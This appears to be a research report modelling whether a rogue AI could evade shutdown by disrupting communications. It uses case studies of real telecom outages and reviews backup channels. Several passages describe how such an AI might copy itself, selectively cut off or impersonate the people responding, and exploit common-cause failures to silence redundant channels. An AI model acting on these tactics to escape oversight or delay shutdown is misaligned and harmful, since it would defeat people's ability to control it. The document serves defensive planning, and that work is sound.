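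Past cyberattacks give some reason to doubt that an attacker could keep communications down for long. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, concludes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations and that most cyber activity has served only tactical purposes. He expects AI to affect the reasons for this, some more than others, so an AI may be able to do more than human attackers have done.

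Even 10% availability is enough to send a short order. Suppose every repair takes exactly two days and the service then works for 5 hours 20 minutes. Someone who tries to send a message at a random moment will wait a little under a day on average, and never more than two days. The sender does not have to be at the keyboard when service returns, because ordinary email systems hold undelivered messages and try again later. An order to switch off a data centre and the reply confirming it would both go through within a few minutes of service returning.

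In the example with a 14-day window, a two-day delay to that order would fall far short of the nine days the AI needs. With a six-day window, the same delay could be enough if the AI itself lost less than a day.

Longer exchanges would be delayed much more. If investigators at several companies need 20 hours of working connections to compare files and argue about what they mean, the same pattern of failures would stretch the work over roughly seven to nine days. Repeated disruption would therefore do the most harm while people were still trying to identify the AI or persuade a foreign government to act, and much less once they had agreed on an order.

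### What the AI loses in an outage

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI depends on: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and the power system. He thinks it needs all five to function worldwide but could survive in one place or region with only some of them. Over a few days, the AI would have little use for new robots or factories, which leaves data centres, networks and power.

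How long an outage delays the AI depends on what it still has to do to become safe. If it is copying itself to new machines, paying human helpers or persuading them to rent a building, it has to stop until the links return. But if it already has the computers it needs and is finishing a piece of work inside one data centre, the cables in the building are enough and *A* may be close to zero.

A one-day outage is most likely to be decisive when the window is very short, as it is when the AI only needs to spread. But spreading requires the network, so the outage would delay the AI about as much as it delayed people, and sometimes more. This weakens the communications argument. The AI would do better to finish copying itself first, and it would then gain from an outage only if the copies were still on machines that people could find and switch off.

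Copies of the AI that lose contact with each other can keep following earlier instructions. They can't combine their computing power or warn one another that circumstances have changed, but people would have similar problems. Identical copies might cope better than government departments, because each could work out what the others would probably do. No evidence from a real conflict shows how large this advantage would be.

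A blackout might be very effective at stopping people from communicating, but data centres need power too, and their generators run only until the fuel is gone. An AI would have to keep its own power on while communications failed for everyone else, or finish its work before the generators stopped.

### Could anyone shut down the internet?

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. One option was to shut down the global internet.

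He found few, if any, central points from which anyone could do this. Thousands of organisations run parts of the internet, and many of the most important ones are outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect a disturbance on that scale and would probably begin reversing it automatically. Disconnecting the equipment by hand would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between countries. Even then, traffic would probably slow rather than stop, because satellites, private cables and links within countries would still carry some of it.

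Vermeer also thinks the AI might cope with a shutdown better than its opponents. Some of the services that help people find things on the internet exist for human convenience, and a capable AI could do without them. It might also set up new routes through systems it already controlled. A shutdown would contain the AI without destroying it, so people would have to organise the rest of the response without the internet. In terms of the timing condition, they would be accepting a large *H* in the hope of an even larger *A*, and Vermeer doubts that *A* would be larger.

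Vermeer applies a similar test to a more extreme option, detonating nuclear weapons in space to produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics on the ground. Among other conditions, the pulse would have to harm the AI's ability to threaten people more than it harmed their ability to keep responding. If the AI survived in shielded machines or restored itself from backups, people would have crippled their own computing, communications and power without stopping it. He considers it extremely unlikely that all his conditions could be met.

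Another of his options, still speculative, depends on the network. People might build AI tools that spread from computer to computer to find and remove copies of the rogue AI. He suggests using these tools first and restricting the internet afterwards. An AI that cut the network early could block the tools and any remote shutdown command, and would gain time even if every official could still make phone calls.

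Some of the obstacles Vermeer describes would not apply to an AI trying to cut people off. The United States would need the consent of foreign companies and governments, or a way to force them. An AI that could break into their systems would need neither. It could also prepare in secret for months, then act in many places at once. If many networks relied on the same flawed software, the AI might cause a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several channels that people thought were independent.

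An AI without robots or human helpers can't unplug a cable. Like a government, it would also face a variety of owners, equipment and alternative routes, and automatic systems that could undo its changes. So Vermeer's findings are good evidence against a lasting outage of the whole internet, whoever tries to cause it, but weaker evidence against a brief outage or one confined to a single country.

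### Cutting off only the responders

An AI could try to disconnect only the people organising the response and leave the rest of the network running, including its own links. Of all the ways to cut communications, this has the most favourable timing for the AI, because *H* could be large while *A* stayed close to zero. The redundancy of the global internet would also be much less of an obstacle, because the AI would have far fewer connections to cut.

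But the AI would have to know who the responders were, and the list would change as they brought in new companies and governments. It would also have to find every channel each of them might use. A minister whose phone fails can borrow a neighbour's, and since short orders are enough, a single missed channel might carry the decisive one. The smaller the area the AI disrupts, the easier it is for people to walk or drive out of it and call from somewhere else.

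Selective disruption therefore avoids much of the problem of scale but requires much better information. An AI with such detailed access to the responders' communications might prefer to read their messages or forge replies while they still trusted the channel. Cutting them off would be more attractive once they stopped trusting it, or if the AI only needed to delay one decision for a few hours.

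### The cost of being noticed

An outage can also shorten the response time, because it gives people who suspected nothing a reason to start looking.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the window is 14 days and that people who suspected nothing would need 12 days to recognise the AI and stop it. A net delay of more than two days would defeat them. If the outage alarmed them so much that they needed only five days, apart from the delay it caused, the AI would need a net delay of more than nine days. An outage that caused a net delay of seven days would therefore save the AI if nobody took it for an attack, but people would still stop the AI in time if the outage alarmed them this much.

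This drawback is smaller for an AI that people have already identified, although such an AI may still be hiding where its copies run. Karnofsky imagines AIs dividing themselves among several headquarters, some on other people's hardware, so governments could know what they were fighting without knowing where all of it was. If those copies kept communicating during a wide outage, their links would be among the few still carrying traffic, and investigators could try to trace them. The copies could go silent to avoid this, but then the outage would delay the AI too.

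## How long do large communications outages last?

The delay an outage causes people (*H*) mostly ends once the people organising a response can exchange short messages again. Operators usually record when service returned to the first customers and when it returned to everyone. The first time is often the better guide to *H*, but investigators comparing evidence may have to wait until service is closer to fully restored.

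Six outages between 2017 and 2025 show how much the length of outages varies. The main source on Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the country's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC. The main source on the American operator AT&T is the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) by the US communications regulator, the FCC, which also tracked the recovery in Puerto Rico. VEON, the parent company of the Ukrainian operator Kyivstar, announced each stage of Kyivstar's recovery, including the near-complete return of service in *Kyivstar restores services in all categories* (2023). The times for Tonga and for Spain and Portugal are approximate.

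| Outage | Cause | Who lost service | First restoration | Full restoration | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, Canada, July 2022 | Mistake during an upgrade | More than 12 million customers | About 16 hours | About 26 hours | Other operators; a few calls on Rogers' older mobile networks |
| AT&T, United States, February 2024 | Wrongly configured equipment | More than 125 million devices | About 2 hours, for the emergency services' network | More than 12 hours | Other operators; emergency alerts |
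| Kyivstar, Ukraine, December 2023 | Cyberattack that erased central systems | About 24 million users | 15 hours for some fixed lines, 37 hours for the first mobile calls | About 7 days | Other operators; most military communications |
| Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico, September 2017 | Storm damage and loss of power | Most of about 3.3 million residents | Gradual, with 14% of cell sites working after two weeks | About 6 months, nearly complete | About 4% of cell sites; a few radio stations |
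| Tonga, January 2022 | Volcanic eruption that broke undersea cables | About 100,000 people | Within a week, for limited satellite calls | About 5 weeks for the international cable, 18 months for the domestic one | Satellite phones |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Collapse of the electricity grid | More than 50 million people lost power, and many later lost mobile service | A few hours in some areas | About 16 hours for the transmission grid | Sites with batteries or generators; broadcast radio |

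The number of people affected is a poor predictor of how long an outage will last. AT&T's outage affected more than a thousand times as many devices as Tonga has people, but it was over within a day because engineers could undo the mistake from a keyboard. Tonga had to wait for a ship to repair its undersea cable.

### Rogers: 14 hours to find the fault

Rogers carried its mobile, landline and internet traffic over a single core network, the central equipment that directs traffic between a company's customers and the outside world. In July 2022 Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade. It had first rated the upgrade high risk, but its scoring algorithm lowered the rating because earlier phases had gone well, and by the sixth phase the rating was low. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people.

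At 4:43am on 8 July, Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited the information reaching the core of the company's network. The core began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 Rogers had lost service across Canada.

Engineers normally examined and repaired distant equipment through a separate management system, but that system depended on the core too. Rogers' control centre had no backup connection from another company. Technicians had to travel to the equipment, and at first nobody could read the error logs that would have helped find the fault.

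Staff also had trouble reaching one another. Rogers had a plan for assembling an emergency team and correctly put the outage in its most serious category, but most employees used Rogers for both their mobile phones and their home internet. Staff reached the control centre two hours and seven minutes after the deletion. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers sent SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites so technicians there could talk to the people directing the repair. Late that evening, it was still sending staff out to bring in what they needed.

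Rogers was also slow to tell others about the outage. At 6am, more than an hour after Rogers had itself caused the outage, its chief technology officer warned his counterparts at the rival operators Bell and Telus of possible cyberattacks. Rogers told the companies that run the emergency-call network at 8:39, its customers at 8:54 and the regulator at 11:19. The firm that distributes Canada's public emergency alerts learned of the outage from news reports and its own loss of service, and had to contact Rogers to ask about it.

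Rogers engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. The company had made several changes that night, and they had to decide which one to reverse. They concentrated on the core equipment that had crashed, but the fault was in the neighbouring equipment that had overloaded it. The manufacturers' specialists, who might have spotted this sooner, were not actively involved in the early stages.

Once engineers understood the problem, some customers had service again within about two hours. Rogers had learned from an outage in April 2021 that millions of phones trying to connect at once could overwhelm the network again, so it let them reconnect gradually. Most customers had service back within about a day, and the outage ended at 7am on 9 July.

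Xona Partners concluded that the lack of other ways to communicate had slowed Rogers' response, but did not estimate by how much. AT&T's engineers reversed a similar mistake in about two hours, which gives a rough comparison. Rogers took about 12 hours longer, but lost communications may not explain all of the difference, because the networks were different and Rogers' engineers also had to work out which of several changes had caused the failure.

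Of these six cases, Rogers is the best evidence that an outage can delay the people trying to fix it. The company had the expertise and authority to fix its network, but struggled for several hours to bring the right people and information together. People trying to stop an AI could have the same problem if their phones and their means of shutting down computers relied on the network that had failed.

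Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency teams backup service from other companies. According to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), the company has confirmed that it carried out all the recommended measures. These should help if Rogers fails alone again, but would help much less if the backup companies failed at the same time.

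### Undoing a mistake and rebuilding a network

At 2:42am Central time on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee connected a misconfigured piece of equipment during routine maintenance. Three minutes later, the network automatically disconnected every device to stop the error from spreading. AT&T's engineers knew within hours what they had to undo. The outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to emergency services.

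Removing the faulty equipment took about two hours, but reconnecting everyone took roughly ten more. So many phones tried to register at once that AT&T's registration systems could not keep up. Engineers had to restart some systems and temporarily close off others. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30pm, although some calls failed after that.

AT&T gave priority to restoring FirstNet, the mobile network it runs for American emergency services. FirstNet's infrastructure was working again by 5am, but AT&T did not tell FirstNet's customers about the outage until 5:53. During a response to an AI, officials on a priority network might therefore be able to talk long before the public could, if they knew service had returned.

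The attack on Kyivstar began at about 5am on 12 December 2023 and erased the systems its engineers needed, so they could not restore service simply by undoing a change. Illia Vitiuk, head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, the SBU, told Reuters that the attack wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. He said it was probably the first cyberattack to completely destroy the core of a telecommunications operator (Insurance Journal, 2024).

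Even so, Kyivstar had partly restored its fixed lines by 8pm the same day, The Fast Mode (2023) reported. Mobile calls began to return at 6pm the next day, according to VEON's *Kyivstar starts restoring voice services on its network following widespread cyber-attack* (2023). By 15 December, customers across the country had mobile internet again and more than 95% of the base stations in government-controlled territory were working, VEON announced in *Kyivstar restores mobile internet across Ukraine, reactivates international roaming* (2023). Kyivstar finished restoring international roaming, the last service to recover fully, on 19 December, its chief executive said in Economichna Pravda's *Kyivstar mobile operator restores 100% of services* (2023).

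Kyivstar also had to avoid giving the attackers another opportunity. The day after the attack, the Security Service of Ukraine warned in *SSU helps Kyivstar restore network operation* that restoring every service in line with security procedures would take time. The company had to replace some lost equipment too, although VEON said in *Kyivstar completes preliminary assessment of the financial impact of the cyberattack* (2024) that it did not expect this and other repair costs to materially affect its 2023 results.

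One badly damaged operator took a week to rebuild, with plenty of help. Recovery could take longer if people had to repair or replace equipment in many places, as they did with customers' modems after the 2022 cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat.

### Waiting for power, crews and ships

A network can also fail because it loses power. Mobile sites usually have batteries that last for hours, and some have generators that run for as long as someone keeps them fuelled. Customers may notice little if the power returns before these run out. Otherwise, sites start to shut down one by one, even though their equipment still works.

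Spain and Portugal came close to this limit. On 28 April 2025, shortly after 12:30pm Spanish time, both mainlands lost almost all their electricity within seconds. Many mobile sites kept working at first but failed during the afternoon as their batteries ran down. Grid operators restored Portugal's transmission network shortly after midnight and Spain's by about 4am. The blackout damaged little equipment, so mobile service mostly recovered as the power returned.

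That pattern would be a problem for an AI trying to stop a response, because people would have known from the first minute that something was badly wrong, and many would still have had a few hours to make calls.

Power did not return in time in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria struck on 20 September 2017. The storm knocked out 95.6% of the island's cell sites, according to NPSTC's *FCC Staff Hurricane Report Details Actions to Bolter Response*. Torres testified to a US House committee that 97% of radio stations went off the air and that no television station was broadcasting.

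Recovery was slow, particularly in the first month. The FCC (2017) counted 86.3% of cell sites out of service on 4 October, two weeks after the storm, and 74.1% on 16 October. Crews made much more progress over the next two months, and the FCC's figure fell to 17.1% by 15 December. It was down to 9.2% on 17 January 2018 and 5.2% on 21 February. These figures are for sites, not people, so they do not show exactly how many residents could make a call.

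Wireless Estimator's *Government watchdog says FCC needs its disaster response role clarified* reported that most of the sites went down because they had no power, and fewer because of tower damage. Restoring phone service therefore depended on repairing the grid or keeping generators running. The FCC collected information on the outages for six months, the longest it had ever done so, according to The Independent.

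A volcanic eruption on 15 January 2022 broke Tonga's only international cable and a domestic cable linking its main island to others further north. Because of Tonga's location, a specialist ship had to come from Papua New Guinea. It then had to find the broken ends and replace tens of kilometres of cable. International service over the cable returned after about five weeks, but the domestic cable took about a year and a half to repair.

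A better-connected country would probably not lose all its international service if one cable broke, because its operators could send some traffic over other cables. People inside the country could also still call one another. Tonga's five-week outage is useful for estimating how long a difficult cable repair can take, but not how long a large country would be cut off.

Both outages that lasted much longer than a week began with extensive physical damage. If an AI caused a network failure only by interfering with software, the outage would look more like those at Rogers, AT&T or Kyivstar, unless the interference also damaged equipment. An AI that destroyed much of the electricity grid might cut off communications for months, but its own computers would need power throughout.

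### What would change if many operators failed together?

In five of the six cases, nobody was trying to keep the network down. The exception was Kyivstar, where Vitiuk said the attackers made several further attempts to damage the company after the main attack, and the SBU helped repel them. This suggests that a determined attacker may not stop after one success, but it also shows that defenders can restore a network while someone is trying to prevent it. One case is too few to tell which side would usually win.

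Most of the cases also left people with an alternative. Kyivstar's customers queued to buy SIM cards from its competitors, although about 1.1 million Ukrainians lived in places with no other operator. In Canada, Rogers customers could borrow a phone from a Bell or Telus customer, and Rogers relied on the same two companies to get its technicians back in contact. If all three companies had failed together, customers would have had fewer ways to make a call and Rogers would probably have taken longer to repair its network.

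Repairs would take even longer if damaged operators needed the same specialists or spare parts. Suppose three operators each suffer an attack as bad as Kyivstar's. All three might recover in about a week if each can rebuild with its own staff, but the last would need about three weeks if they all depend on one outside team that can help only one company at a time. A real case would probably fall in between, because some of the work would not need the outside team.

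Outside help shortened several of the outages. Ukraine's security service worked on Kyivstar's recovery, and Tonga's repair ship came from a country that the eruption had not cut off. An attack on many countries at once could leave fewer people free to help. Vermeer doubts that the whole internet could be shut down, so some networks would probably survive, but they might not be near the people who needed them.

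On the other hand, a simultaneous attack on several operators would be much harder to prepare. The SBU found that Kyivstar's attackers had been in its systems since at least May 2023 and had probably had full access since at least November. They spent seven months preparing an outage in which mobile calls began to return after 37 hours. Vitiuk thought the attack may have been easier because Kyivstar's network resembled that of the Russian operator Beeline. He blamed Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. Sandworm had broken into another Ukrainian operator a year earlier, but the SBU discovered it in time. An AI preparing to attack ten operators would have to avoid discovery at all of them.

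Even the attack on Kyivstar seems to have achieved little beyond the disruption. Vitiuk could not explain why the hackers had chosen 12 December. They did not combine the outage with a major missile or drone strike, which could have made it more harmful. They also gave up a valuable source of intelligence by destroying the network they were spying on.

### Which limits could AI remove?

Sulmeyer gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had the broad and lasting effects that strategists expected:

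- attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do
- complicated rules on classified information have got in their way
- they have had trouble assembling enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale

He thinks the shortage of experts has been the most important limit on attackers, and the one that AI will do most to remove. AI agents that can work somewhat independently could do much of the work that now requires skilled people. If so, the danger may be greater than Kyivstar's experience suggests. An attacker no longer limited by a small number of experts could prepare attacks on many operators at once and keep attacking while they tried to recover.

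His argument concerns AI in general, not an AI acting for itself. Government rules on sharing classified information would presumably not constrain a rogue AI. It is less clear whether the AI could predict the effects of its attacks. Rogers' scoring algorithm rated a change to its network as low risk, and the company's engineers then needed about 14 hours to understand what the change had done. An outside AI would usually know less about the network than those engineers did, even if it reasoned better, and it could be detected if it tested an attack on a live network.

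An AI that wants to use an outage to delay a response has a strong need to predict how long the outage will last. If it expects a week and service returns after a day, it may have exposed itself without gaining a useful delay.

Defenders could use AI too. Rogers spent much of its outage trying to find the fault, and an AI system that could read the logs and compare recent changes might have found it sooner. Someone would first have had to give it access to the logs, and it could do little about a broken cable or a shortage of generators. How much AI would shorten repairs during an attack is therefore as uncertain as how much it would make attacks worse.

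### A range for each cause

The measured figures below come from the six outages. The extrapolated figures are rough estimates for an attack on several operators or regions at once, and no real event has tested them.

| Cause | Measured in one operator or region | Extrapolated to a simultaneous attack |
|---|---|---|
| A change that engineers can reverse | First service after 2 to 16 hours, full service after 12 to 26 hours | Full service after 1 to 4 days |
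| Erased central systems | First service after 15 to 37 hours, full service after about 7 days | First service after 2 to 7 days, full service after 1 to 4 weeks |
| A grid failure with little physical damage | Most power back within about 16 hours | 1 day to about a week |
| Widespread damage to power lines and equipment | Partial service for months, nearly full service after 6 months | Months, but only if the attack caused similar physical damage |
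| Broken undersea cables with no good alternative | 5 weeks to 18 months | Possibly longer, if several repairs had to wait for the same ships |

The upper estimate for reversible changes assumes that engineers would take longer to find the fault without help from other operators, and that the attacker might cause one or two further failures. The estimate for erased systems starts from the week Kyivstar took to recover and adds time because operators would be competing for specialists and equipment. Both estimates would be too low if the attacker could keep breaking in, and too high if operators had prepared well or the attack succeeded at only a few companies. Governments can keep a network off for longer by ordering operators not to restore it, but an AI would be working against operators who were trying to restore service.

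In the earlier example, people need five days to respond. With a six-day window, an AI needs a net delay of more than one day. An outage like Rogers' would be just long enough if it stopped the whole response for its full length and did not delay the AI at all. With a 14-day window, the AI needs a net delay of more than nine days. None of the three failures confined to an operator's own systems lasted that long, even counting to full restoration. The extrapolated figures suggest that a simultaneous attack that erased central systems might cause that much delay, but only if people could do very little with the limited service that returned during the first week.

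## Which public and emergency channels keep working in an outage?

At least one channel kept working in each of those six outages. Satellite phones worked in Tonga, for example, and broadcast radio worked in Spain and Portugal. Whether a working channel shortens the delay to a response (*H*) depends on who can use it and how much traffic it can carry.

Governments prepare for outages by giving important users priority on shared networks and by maintaining out-of-band channels, which use separate equipment. Priority can get a call through a crowded network, but not through one that has stopped working.

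| Channel | Reach | Capacity | Backup power | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GETS and WPS, priority calling in the United States | Nationwide, where the phone companies' networks work | Ordinary phone calls | Whatever the phone companies have | Approved staff in government, critical infrastructure and some non-profits |
| FirstNet, a US mobile service for emergency workers | Nearly the whole population | Calls, video and data | Batteries and generators at many sites | Emergency services and organisations that support them |
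| TETRA, a radio standard for emergency services in Europe | Nationwide in many countries, or a few kilometres directly between handsets | Group calls and short messages | Usually hours, longer at important sites | Police, fire, ambulance and other approved agencies |
| Emergency alerts to mobile phones | Compatible phones near a working mobile site | A short text, one way | The same as the mobile sites | Authorised officials send, the public receives |
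| Hardened US broadcast stations | About 90% of the population | Speech, one way | Generators with fuel for weeks | Authorised officials send, anyone with a radio receives |
| SHARES, a US shortwave radio programme | Hundreds or thousands of kilometres | Speech or slow data | Varies, often generators or batteries | Approved government and critical infrastructure organisations |
| Amateur radio | From one town to the whole world | Speech or slow data | Car batteries, solar panels, generators | Licensed operators, who can pass on messages for others |
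| Satellite phones | Most of the world, outdoors | Calls and short messages | The handset's battery | Anyone with a handset and a subscription |
| Satellite links to ordinary phones | Outdoors, in countries where an operator offers them | Mostly texts | The phone's battery | Customers with a compatible phone |

### Priority on a shared network

The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) gives each user a PIN that puts their calls ahead of others on American landline networks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs it. According to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS)*, 98% of these calls get through congested or degraded networks, and they do not cut off calls already in progress. The Wireless Priority Service (WPS) is a similar service for mobile phones. All nationwide American mobile operators and some regional ones offer it, according to CISA's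 *Priority Telecommunications Services (PTS)* (2024).

The high success rate applies only to networks that are still carrying calls. GETS relies on the phone companies' own equipment, so a failure like Rogers' would stop priority calls too, though a user could still try a phone from another operator. CISA's *GETS Fact Sheet* (2019) reports more than 375,000 users in over 11,750 organisations. That is plenty for coordinating a hurricane response, but it is only about one American in 900.

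FirstNet gives emergency workers priority, reserves radio frequencies for them, and can push other users off a crowded mobile site. But AT&T runs it largely on the same infrastructure as its commercial service, so the February 2024 outage cut off FirstNet's users too. AT&T restored them first. AT&T can also send out portable mobile sites with satellite links, which are much closer to an out-of-band channel, but crews have to drive them to where people need them.

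### Channels with their own equipment

European emergency services mostly use TETRA networks, which have their own base stations and switches. A base station that loses contact with the rest of the network can usually still connect nearby handsets. If the station fails completely, the handsets can connect directly to one another over a short distance. A police officer can therefore still reach colleagues nearby, but perhaps not a ministry in the capital.

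Separate base stations do not make a network fully independent. In June 2017, forest fires in central Portugal burned cables that connected parts of the country's TETRA network, and emergency crews had trouble communicating. Britain, France and Finland are also giving up some of that separation by moving their emergency services to 4G and 5G systems that use commercial mobile networks. Emergency workers will be able to send video and far more data, but a fault at a commercial operator will be more likely to affect them.

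Emergency alerts can reach large numbers of people without congesting the network, because each mobile site broadcasts a single message to all the phones around it. The British government tested its system across the country on 7 September 2025. The mobile networks were working that day, so the test could show how many phones would receive an alert but not whether the government could send one during an outage. Broadcast radio is more likely to work if the mobile network is down. The US government supports 77 radio stations with backup generators and protected equipment so officials can still address the public in a disaster. Listeners can't reply, but officials wouldn't need much of a reply to an order to switch off data centres.

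Shortwave radio depends least on anyone else's equipment. The upper atmosphere bends its signals back towards the ground, so two stations can communicate over hundreds or thousands of kilometres with no equipment between them. SHARES, another CISA programme, links thousands of shortwave stations that belong to government agencies and companies. The United States also has around 750,000 licensed amateur radio operators, some of whom travelled to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria to pass messages for the Red Cross.

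Shortwave is slow, however. At 2,400 bits per second, for example, a 500-character order would take about two seconds to send once the stations had made contact, but a gigabyte of server logs would take more than five weeks. The stations would also need trained operators, and atmospheric conditions change through the day. Amateur rules generally forbid encryption, so an AI with access to a receiver could listen to what the amateurs sent.

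Satellite phones are easier to use and work almost anywhere with a clear view of the sky. A call between two of them on the same satellite network can avoid the local phone companies, but a call to an ordinary phone can't. Ordinary phones have begun to connect to satellites too. In the United States, T-Mobile launched a commercial service using Starlink satellites in July 2025, and the Australian operator Telstra had extended its satellite messaging to more phones by December, according to TelSoc's *News and Events*. These services help most when a storm has destroyed the mobile towers. They may not help if the operator's central systems have failed, because the operator usually still has to recognise the customer and route the message.

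Satellite networks can also fail all at once. On 24 July 2025 a fault in the software that ran Starlink's core network interrupted service around the world for about two and a half hours. Starlink would have been an out-of-band backup for someone whose local operator had failed, but everyone who had chosen it for that purpose lost it at the same time.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, recommend keeping non-digital means of communication because they might be the only reliable ones left if an autonomous AI weapon had spread through computer networks. They add that organisations often don't follow such long-standing advice, because of its cost or because they trust their digital defences. Their case for keeping backup channels separate from those networks is sound, but the equipment does not have to be old.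 A digital radio that never connects to another network is also very hard to attack remotely. An analogue telephone is much less protected than it appears if its calls travel through the phone company's computers.

### Optus: ordinary calls worked and emergency calls did not

Australia's emergency number, Triple Zero (000), runs over the public phone networks. On 18 September 2025 it failed for almost 14 hours for many customers of Optus, the country's second-largest operator, in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Optus commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, reproduced a detailed account of her findings.

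Shortly after midnight, engineers at Optus' contractor Nokia took a gateway out of service for a firewall upgrade without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then went through another gateway, but most emergency calls did not. Of 605 attempts to call Triple Zero during the outage, 455 failed, 84 connected by another route within Optus and 66 connected through a rival's network. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reported that the review linked two deaths to the failed calls.

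Both rival networks were working, and an Australian phone that can't make an emergency call on its own network is supposed to switch to any other network in range. Schott did not fully explain why this so rarely happened. Optus had set an emergency-call timer at ten seconds, while other Australian operators used 150 to 600 seconds, and the short setting seems to have made switching less likely. Some phones also lost time searching for 3G networks that no longer existed. Even a successful switch could take 40 to 60 seconds. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* quoted Schott's view that people in an emergency would be unlikely to wait that long in silence.

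Two changes meant to reduce risk contributed to the failure. Optus had shortened the timer to help certain Google phones retry failed emergency calls. An engineer had also decided to take the gateway out of service as a precaution, although none of the previous six upgrades of this kind had needed it.

Optus told Nokia to put the gateway back into service at 2:20pm, and emergency calls recovered within minutes. But nearly all of the outage had passed before anyone at Optus understood there was one. Alarms had gone off soon after the work began, but engineers attributed the first to the upgrade and did not investigate the second. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so it did not see the failures in particular states. From 10:13am, customers rang to say they could not reach Triple Zero, but call-centre staff followed a script and did not pass the reports on. Optus tested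 the service only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31pm.

Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls for all of Australia, did not notice the outage either. It told a parliamentary inquiry that it first learned of the outage from Optus' televised press conference, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Telstra's own systems were working normally, but the failed calls never reached them.

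Schott found at least ten mistakes and blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post by a writer on software failures, objects that she never established why each decision had seemed reasonable to the people who made it. For example, three reviewers missed the error in the upgrade procedure, and the engineer then followed the procedure correctly. This criticism is persuasive, because telling engineers to be more careful would not have shown them the failures hidden by the national total.

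The official response is still under way. In late 2025 the regulator, ACMA, registered a revised code on emergency calls and a new one on testing networks and phones (*Action on telco consumer protections*, 2026). Optus (2026) said in May that it had expanded automated test calls and set up a team to monitor Triple Zero around the clock. In July ACMA (2026) took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its legal duties during the outage, and the court has not yet ruled.

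The Optus outage lasted most of a day and few people noticed, even though nobody was trying to hide it. That is worrying because a selective failure of this kind would suit a hostile AI best. Ordinary calls still worked, though, so a caller who knew another number for the ambulance service could have used it. People coordinating a shutdown would probably know several ways to reach one another, and they would notice within minutes if a colleague stopped answering.

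### Why counting channels misleads

Suppose someone has a landline, a mobile, a satellite phone and a radio, and each has a 50% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

Now add a 30% chance of a common-cause failure that disables all four. In the other 70% of cases, the channels fail independently as before. The chance of losing everything becomes

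0.3 + (0.7 × 0.0625) ≈ 0.34

or 34%. Part of this increase comes from the channels being less reliable than before, since each now has a 65% chance of failing. But that is not the main reason. If each channel's overall chance of failure stays at 50% and the common cause accounts for part of it, the chance of losing all four is still about 30%. A test of each channel by itself would find no difference between this arrangement and the one with a 6% risk.

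The same assumptions can be used to compare ways of reducing the risk.

| Arrangement | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| Four channels, no common cause | 6% |
| Four channels, 30% chance of a common cause | 34% |
| A fifth channel that the common cause also disables | 32% |
| Four channels, with the common cause reduced to 10% | 16% |
| Four channels, one of which the common cause can't affect | 19% |

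Making one of the four existing channels independent cuts the risk by almost half. Adding a fifth exposed channel barely reduces it, and no number of exposed channels could bring it below 30%. These probabilities are only illustrations, and nobody has good figures for an attack by an AI.

Channels that seem separate often depend on the same electricity, long-distance links, core software or time signals. Landlines, mobile sites and broadcasters all need power, and their generators may depend on the same fuel deliveries. Rival mobile operators may lease capacity in the same long-distance cable or buy core software from the same manufacturer. Networks use time signals to keep equipment in step and to check that digital certificates, which machines use to identify one another, are still valid.

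On 8 July 2026, Telstra's mobile network rejected 40 to 50% of calls because of a wrong date. After maintenance, one of the company's time servers had set its date back by 1,024 weeks, to 2006, and the error spread through the network. The outage affected 8.8 million customers, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million-user outage*. Technicians identified the faulty device in just under three hours and most services were working by 10am, but a related fault continued to block some emergency calls until the next day.

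IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Update* reported that trains stopped too, because the company that manages much of Australia's rail network used Telstra's 4G service to talk to drivers. CNA's *Telstra CEO points to undocumented software change for outage in Senate testimony* reported that the outage also disrupted wireless payments. Telstra's *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage* acknowledges that an outside investigation found that nobody at Telstra had clear responsibility for the timing system and that the company had not treated it as critical. Before the outage, someone listing the rail company's communications might well have included the mobile network but missed the timing system it depended on.

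A backup can also contain a fault that appears only when people need it. On 24 September 2025, six days after the Optus outage, a call to Triple Zero from a Samsung phone failed in New South Wales although no network was down. The Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) describes a wider problem that the resulting investigation uncovered. Some older Samsung phones might not reach Triple Zero if the Telstra and Optus networks were both unavailable and only Vodafone's was left. Operators could not fix about 49,000 of these phones with a software update.

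A deliberate attack by an AI makes it harder to judge whether channels are independent. Unlike a storm, an AI could seek out the channels that still work, so even channels that share no equipment might fail together. The best protection is a mixture of channels that would require quite different kinds of attack. An AI that is very good at breaking into computers might shut down three phone companies' networks and still have no way to silence a shortwave radio that runs off a car battery.

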